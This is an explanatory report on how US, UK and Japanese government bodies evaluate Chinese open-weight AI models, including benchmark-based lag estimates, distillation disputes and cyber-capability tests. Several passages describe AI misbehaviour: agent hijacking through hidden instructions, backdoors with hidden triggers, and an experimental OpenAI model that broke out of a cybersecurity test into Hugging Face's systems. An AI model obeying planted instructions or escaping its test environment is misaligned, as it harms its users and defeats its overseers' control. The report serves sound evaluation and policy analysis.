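# How governments assess foreign open-weight AI models for national security risk, and what comparative evaluations can tell them

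## What is being assessed, by whom, and which risks are at issue

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from companies in China. Governments elsewhere have begun to test them and draw conclusions about national security from the results. The United States does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Japan has an AI Safety Institute. All three bodies have tested some of the same Chinese models, but they have different mandates and do not always mean the same thing by "risk".

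### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples. To produce an answer, a program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into the next fragment of text. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

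GLM-5, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, or weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At one byte per weight, its files take up about 744 gigabytes. The model is too large to run on a laptop, but a company, a university or a criminal group can rent servers that can run it.

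Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented computers. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives commands to install a program called vLLM, start it with the model loaded, and send a question to "localhost", which refers to the computer the command runs on. The question and the answer stay on that machine. The weights come in a file format that holds numbers and no executable code, so they cannot open a connection to Z.ai.

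However, many people now run models as agents, meaning that surrounding software lets the model act through tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent can use these tools to send data out, but the data leaves through the user's own software and permissions, and an administrator can block or log it.

With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or another provider. The user reaches them over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to connect to the model. The operator receives every document or piece of code the user submits and can keep it. Someone using DeepSeek's own app sends text to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, while someone using the same weights through an American cloud company sends it to that company. Concerns about data collection therefore apply to the service, and testing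 the weights cannot settle them.

CAISI tests a model's weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud-based servers. It did not use the API of Z.ai or any other company hosting the model, and it warned that results from those services might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

People often call open-weight models "open source". Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls this imprecise shorthand because developers do not usually publish the training data or code. When assessing GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI can run the model as often as it likes and inspect all its weights, but it cannot examine the data Z.ai trained it on.

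UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists the advantages of open release. Users can host the model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for computing. The provider cannot change or retire the model after users have built on it. Open weights also help collaboration and innovation, and some safety research, including part of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team, requires them.

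Hall gives an example from the summer of 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It completed the investigation with a Chinese open-weight model.

### How the question arose

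In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time, and anyone could download it for free. That July the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the government to evaluate frontier Chinese models for national security risks. In September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models.

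The releases then came faster. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year, and Moonshot and Alibaba released upgraded models around the same time. NIST lists CAISI evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released 16 June) and GLM-5.3 (released 14 August). By mid-2026, CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, selling access for much less than their American competitors, whose lead had shrunk to months.

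### Five routes to harm

A foreign open-weight model can affect a country's security in at least five ways. It may give dangerous skills to anyone who downloads it. It may have faults that expose the people who adopt it. Its developer may have built in behaviour that serves someone else. Its users may come to depend on a foreign supplier. It is also evidence of how strong a rival has become. Assessors need different evidence for each, and the developer's nationality matters a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

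If a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, publishing its weights gives that help to anyone with enough computing power. The operator of a hosted service can watch for abuse, ban accounts, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI stresses that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. The risk from dangerous capabilities does not depend on where the developer is, since an American model with the same capabilities, released on the same terms, would help the same criminals.

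A government can regulate a domestic developer or talk to it before a release, but it has much less influence over a foreign one. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, concludes that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

Faults in a model can endanger people who use it for honest purposes. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail, and an agent that reads them may carry them out as though they came from its user. American models are vulnerable too, but CNAS treats such weaknesses as a specifically Chinese risk because it thinks China's security services are uniquely placed to exploit them. This is plausible for a service hosted in China, where the operator sees the traffic, but less so for self-hosted weights,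 which any intelligence service or criminal group can download and search for the same flaws.

A developer's nationality matters most for risks from behaviour built into the model. The most serious is a backdoor, which is behaviour that a developer deliberately places in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase in the input. Political slant in the answers is less serious and much easier to see. CNAS argues that the Chinese party-state erases the boundaries between state, military and private business. If so, a Chinese company could hardly refuse an order to tamper with a model, and assessors have good reason to look for tampering. That alone does not show that any particular set of weights has been tampered with.

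Dependence on a foreign supplier can be a risk even if the model has no flaws. CNAS warns that wide adoption of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage over the countries and companies that rely on them. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working whatever the supplier or the Chinese government does, but users can lose access to new versions, fixes and familiar tools. New versions may also come with different licence terms. Z.ai published GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which is standard and very permissive, but its page for GLM-5.3 lists a licence specific to that model. A company that has built its products around one family of models is exposed to such decisions, though much less than a customer of a hosted service, whose access can end overnight.

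The remaining route does not require anyone outside China to use the model. CNAS separates the global spread of Chinese systems from what it calls "state instrumentalization", the party's own use of AI for purposes such as military operations, surveillance and espionage. The Chinese state could use a domestic model for these ends whether or not the developer published it. Publication gives foreign governments an unusually good look at a rival's technology, but the developer may have a stronger model it has not released, so the published one shows only the minimum it can do.

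CNAS also objects to ranking models against each other. It wants governments to measure risk in absolute terms, because a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat whether or not an American system is better. This seems right for misuse, because a stronger American model doesn't help a hospital under attack unless its defenders have that model and the time to use it. Judging a rival's strength, however, requires comparison. Much of the confusion over published assessments comes from reading comparative results as absolute ones.

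### The assessing bodies

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name on 3 June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". He said the centre would still make sure that commercial AI remained secure.

Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026) describes a campaign the White House began in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. By the end of that month NIST was using the new term on its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). By early November CAISI had been renamed a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its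 assessment of GLM-5.2 carries the name CAISI.

The mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, touches on all five routes to harm. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. It assesses the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary SI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also looks for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". It works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on methods and some of the testing.

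Two other parts of CAISI's mandate matter when reading its comparisons. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it can test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's agreement. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it measured the full capabilities of several American models using versions the public cannot get, with their system-level safeguards (the filters and monitoring around a hosted service) switched off. CAISI is also supposed to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and to help secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Its mandate therefore gives it a stake in the success of the American side. That does not make its measurements wrong, but a government in a third country will want to see how it made them.

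CAISI is very small for so wide a remit. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. It had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in. It also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

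UK AISI sits inside a government department and has about 200 staff, against some 60 at the American centre, according to Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). It has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its July 2026 study compares open models with closed ones, without sorting them by country. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. The study concerns misuse, and above all how long defenders have to prepare, so its findings about GLM-5.2 are not a judgment of China as a supplier.

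The Japanese institute had only about 30 people in March 2026, including part-timers. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and the Cabinet Office and relevant ministries, including defence, direct it. Its definition of AI safety is broad and rather civilian, covering fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. Its annual report notes that the American remit has widened to national security, and lists the ability to run evaluations in-house as an aim for the coming years. In October 2026 the institute released separate assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both on the models' ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. Its concern was close to the British one: people can use such a model without going through any company's service, which leaves the precautions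 largely to them.

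## How comparative benchmarks turn into a gap in months

Evaluators often express the gap between Chinese and American models as a lag, the time between the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) and the release of a later model that performs equally well on the chosen tests. In spring 2026, for example, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI calculates the lag by combining each model's results on many tests into one score and then comparing release dates. Some of its choices in doing this can change the estimate by months.

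### From test results to a lag

An evaluator first chooses the models to compare and the benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To evaluate V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the set in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made the Chinese model look worst.

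CAISI then runs the downloaded weights with the developer's recommended settings, such as the limits on how much text the model can handle and how long it may reason before answering. To catch set-up errors, it reruns a test for which the developer has published a score and checks that the scores match.

Some tasks are single questions, while in others the model works as an agent, running commands and reading their output over many steps. CAISI gives all models the same agent software and the same limit on tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On the longest tasks the limit is a million "weighted" tokens, where the tokens a model writes count in full and those it reads count for much less.

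A plain average of the results would mislead, because some tasks are much harder than others and not every model has taken every test. CAISI instead uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a method from human testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question at the same time. Here the AI models are the students. Ability and difficulty lie on one scale, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

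P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

In the appendix to its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI writes the same relation as σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The 400 comes from CAISI's charts, which use the same scale as chess ratings, so 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it solves the task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. On the same task, a model with 200 more points has odds of about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance of success. With 400 more points, the odds are 10 to 1, or 91%. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 (from the American company Anthropic) at 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The formula therefore predicts that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

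A computer program finds the scores by adjusting all the abilities and difficulties until the formula fits the recorded results as well as possible. CAISI says it chose this version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Under this version, two AI models that take the same tasks and reach the same total get the same ability score, whichever tasks they solved. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. An AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at programming can therefore get the same score as one with the opposite strengths, though a security agency would see them very differently.

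CAISI plots the ability of AI models against their release dates. It draws a straight line through the American frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier American model, and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is how much earlier the American line reached a given level of ability. A simpler method is to find the American model whose score is closest to a Chinese model's and count the months between their releases.

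The statistical error in V4 Pro's score is small: 28 points either way at 95% confidence, or about two weeks of progress at the American frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, while GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, so the frontier had risen by nearly 60 points a month.

However, this interval covers only errors that the statistical method can detect. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of test conditions using data from six well-known benchmarks. It found that some of the faster estimation methods ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. CAISI's scores come from 35 models, far fewer than the students in a typical exam study, so the real uncertainty may be larger. CAISI has promised a fuller account of its method.

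### The results from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

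That percentage is relative; the absolute difference can be much smaller. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real faults in public software projects, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, a difference of 12 percentage points, according to a table CAISI published that December. The same table includes a less noticed comparison with gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model. V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two cyber tests. The American lead in September 2025 therefore came from closed models, and the Chinese model was often the stronger choice for a company that wanted one it could download.

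Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the evaluation by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that the weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't follow from the performance results, since a model that solves fewer programming tasks is less useful but no more dangerous to its user. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected to the framing on similar grounds, noting that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. Winsome Marketing's *The DeepSeek Report* (2025) was milder, arguing that the rhetoric kept the document from being read as purely technical but that the findings could still be right. It also criticized the benchmarks CAISI had built because outsiders could hardly verify them.

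The cost comparison was weaker than the performance results. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and reported this under a heading that said DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* explains that CAISI paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match performance, and acknowledged the limits of this approach. Some press coverage left out that qualification, including Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, which reported that American models in general cost about 35% less to run.

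CAISI's later publications address some of the objections without mentioning these critics. The V4 Pro evaluation explains how CAISI chose models for the cost comparison. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and the result now favoured the Chinese model. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI used the developers' prices for their hosted services, so the comparison does not cover what a company would spend to run the weights on its own computers.

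The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, between these two evaluations. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for the older Opus 4. Later Chinese models have shown similar unevenness.

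V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was the first in the series for which CAISI's summary gave a lag in months. For GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) instead named a model with similar overall capabilities, GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2.

Chinese developers appear to have gained two months on American ones between April and June, but some of that gain may come from a change of tests. The V4 Pro evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score include a new cyber benchmark but not ARC-AGI-2. On the software, science and mathematics tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was at most slightly better than V4 Pro, and on two of them it was slightly worse.

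### How the choice of tests sets the gap

CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 range from near parity to a very large gap. The table gives percentages for GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and two Anthropic models, excluding the cyber tests.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
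| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad problems in science | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 or more* | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in public software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
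| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |

*The exact figure is 79.5.

Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, although GLM-5.2 appeared to have caught up on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and it is scored by how many hidden checks the new version passes.

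Part of the reason is saturation. Once every model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer separate them. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview differ by less than one percentage point on OTIS AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Near the ceiling, even that small difference changes the odds of success by a factor of 2.8, as much as the 14-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified does. But the SWE-Bench Verified gap was measured on 489 problems, while the OTIS AIME difference is within the margin of error. Saturated tests therefore add mostly noise to the comparison.

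A separate problem is contamination, since a model's training data may include a test's questions or answers. The tasks in SWE-Bench Verified come from 12 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the fixes are also public, so both can end up in training data even if the developer isn't trying to cheat. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, so a good score is more likely to reflect skill than memory.

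Models score lower on such tests than their developers' claims suggest. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only matched one about eight months old on CAISI's own.

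This does not prove that the developers trained on the tests. PortBench is private, but unlike the public benchmarks, it also demands a long piece of work in which one early mistake can spoil the rest. A model might do badly because it has not seen the tasks or because it is poor at long tasks. CAISI could separate the two explanations by publishing results on a fresh set of problems built exactly like SWE-Bench Verified. Readers also have to trust that the PortBench tasks are fair, because outsiders cannot check them. This matters because the test accounts for a large part of the gap.

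### Prompts, compression and budgets

The way an evaluator runs a test also affects the score. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and give its confidence. Without those few lines, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. That is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models on these tests, so with a plainer prompt the same model would have appeared clearly behind.

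CAISI ran the model in FP8, a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 and so needs half the memory. It chose FP8 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to its users. The rounding can make a model slightly worse, so CAISI checked that little had been lost by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. This check is better evidence for short questions than for long agent tasks, where small errors can add up over hundreds of steps.

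CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. It is therefore unsafe to compare one evaluator's score for a Chinese model with another's score for an American one. Giving models equal token budgets makes a comparison more consistent, but it favours models that reach an answer in fewer tokens, and an attacker with plenty of computing power would not have to keep to the limit.

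### Other estimates of the lag

The research group Epoch AI also uses IRT to combine many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average is close to CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. That gap averaged three months in its October 2025 estimate and four months in its May 2026 estimate. The seven-month and four-month figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different groups of models.

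The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, six to seven months in cyber, and four months in general capability.

The estimated gap depends on the index used, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score, 3.4 months earlier. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a gap of six months.

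Public tests may explain much of this disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found the same trend on public and private tests, but the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also describes an error that can overstate the gap. People with private tests often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoids this by running the weights itself.

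Opinion on the gap between Chinese and American models shifted quickly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce) quotes him dismissing the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. Within days, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

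Some estimates give the gap as a difference in performance instead of in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such a number means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. For example, GLM-5.2 was within two points of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond but 38 points behind it on PortBench.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain part of the uneven pattern. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers doing it with American models, against the American companies' terms of service.

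Mahmood (2026) collected the accusations in testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, over 13 million of them by the Chinese developer MiniMax. OpenAI, Google and xAI have made similar complaints. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation in an advisory (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

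In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In a passage in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not intentionally include such data in the final phase of pre-training. Pre-training is the first long stage of training, so the statement does not cover later stages.

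Distillation can only pass on skills that appear in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why K3 did well on general tests and much less well on cyber attacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so answers collected from its Claude models would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced attack code. CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with these filters off, so they measured skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

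The explanation is plausible for K3, but it fits GLM-5.2 badly. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber, so it was closer to the frontier in the skill that American companies try hardest to withhold. Blocked answers also don't explain the gap on PortBench, because there is no safety reason to stop a model from translating an ordinary program into another language. Imitation might still contribute to that gap if a model learns the form of good answers more easily than the ability to keep a long task on course. Contamination and tuning for well-known benchmarks would produce much the same scores, and test results alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

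Mahmood also thinks copying would naturally keep Chinese models a few months behind the American frontier, as they have been for years, whereas independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce so steady a pattern. But the gap has not been very steady, given Epoch's range of four to 14 months. Developers who read the same published research and buy slightly older chips could also trail the frontier without copying any outputs. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

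If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, protecting those outputs better would lengthen the lag. If they do not, a government that counted on such protection would have less time than it forecast.

### Relative and absolute risk

In *Red Lines*, CNAS argues that governments should judge risk in absolute terms, by asking whether a Chinese system has crossed specific thresholds at which it can do serious harm. This is partly because policy built on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap ...". The reactions to Kimi K3 bear this out.

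CAISI's scale can't be used on its own to answer the question CNAS asks. Adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 800 has meaning only in relation to the tasks a model with that score can do. The same data can still support an absolute assessment if the tasks are well chosen. If experts agreed that completing a certain task marked a dangerous level of skill, and the task's difficulty were 1,000, the formula would give V4 Pro, at 800, a 24% chance of solving it and GPT-5.5, at 1,260, an 82% chance.

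Someone who has downloaded the weights can try again after a failure. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give V4 Pro a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to fail in the same way each time, and in a real attack a failure may alert the defenders. Still, where a failed attempt has few consequences, an American lead of several months may offer much less protection than a chart suggests.

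CNAS does not apply its own standard consistently. One of the findings it says support absolute measurement is a relative figure, which is that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The ratio would be the same if the rates were 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%, and a company deciding whether to use such an agent needs to know the actual rates.

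Governments also have to decide which models must meet the threshold. CNAS attributes the most significant risks to the Chinese political system, which capability tests do not measure. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Red Lines* with a critical introduction, argues that the "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for holding China back. An absolute standard would be open to that charge if governments applied it only to Chinese models or set the threshold after seeing the results. At least for misuse, they could set the threshold in advance and apply it to every open-weight model, including American ones.

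Lags remain useful once a government has set a threshold for a dangerous skill. American closed models usually reach a new level of skill first, and evaluators can test them when they do. If the lag for that skill is six months, the government can expect to have about that long to repair software or warn hospitals and power companies before a downloadable model catches up. It needs the lag for the dangerous skill rather than the general lag, which averages over mathematics, science and programming. It also needs the range of past lags, because a plan that assumes the average will be too slow about half the time.

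## Testing for dangerous capability in cyber and biology

Governments can measure cyberattack skills better than any other dangerous capability, because a computer can run attack code and check whether it works. The nearest equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial with human participants, and there is far less published evidence on the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

### What the cyber tests measure

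Some tests use short tasks that each require one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. UK AISI grades these tasks by the level of expertise at which a person could normally solve them. Of the 70 tasks in its July 2026 study, 18 were graded as solvable by someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 were graded at the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 at the level of a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 at the level of an expert with more than ten years.

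ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program misbehave. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A grading program runs the result and records which of 16 milestones it reaches. The lowest involve little more than a crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. The score is the share of all milestones reached, so a model can score 30% without finishing an exploit.

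Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can complete a long attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a chain of 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A model's rank can change from one kind of test to another. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI measured 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%.

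These tests are easier than a real attack. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, nothing happens when the model does something that would set off an alarm, and its builders made sure a successful attack was possible. ExploitBench runs V8 without the sandbox, the protective barrier that confines web code in a real browser. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that a full score therefore doesn't mean control of the victim's computer. The flaws are also public, so contamination is possible here too.

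Test conditions can also understate the danger. An evaluator fixes the tools and budget and then lets the model work without help, while an attacker can give it hints, change its tools and keep trying. The Japanese institute therefore warns that a failure under one set of conditions does not prove that an open-weight model lacks the skill.

### UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag

For its July study, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run. It then looked for closed models that had performed about as well as each open one. The institute used 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. When it repeated the exercise with the full suite and 50 million tokens per task, the open models matched the same closed models as before.

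On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. On "The Last Ones" it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated GLM-5.2's lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

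That headline overstates DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability. The model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when new. UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

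The study also provides little evidence about how soon open models would match the closed models of April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched models from February or earlier, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever recorded. The institute said its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

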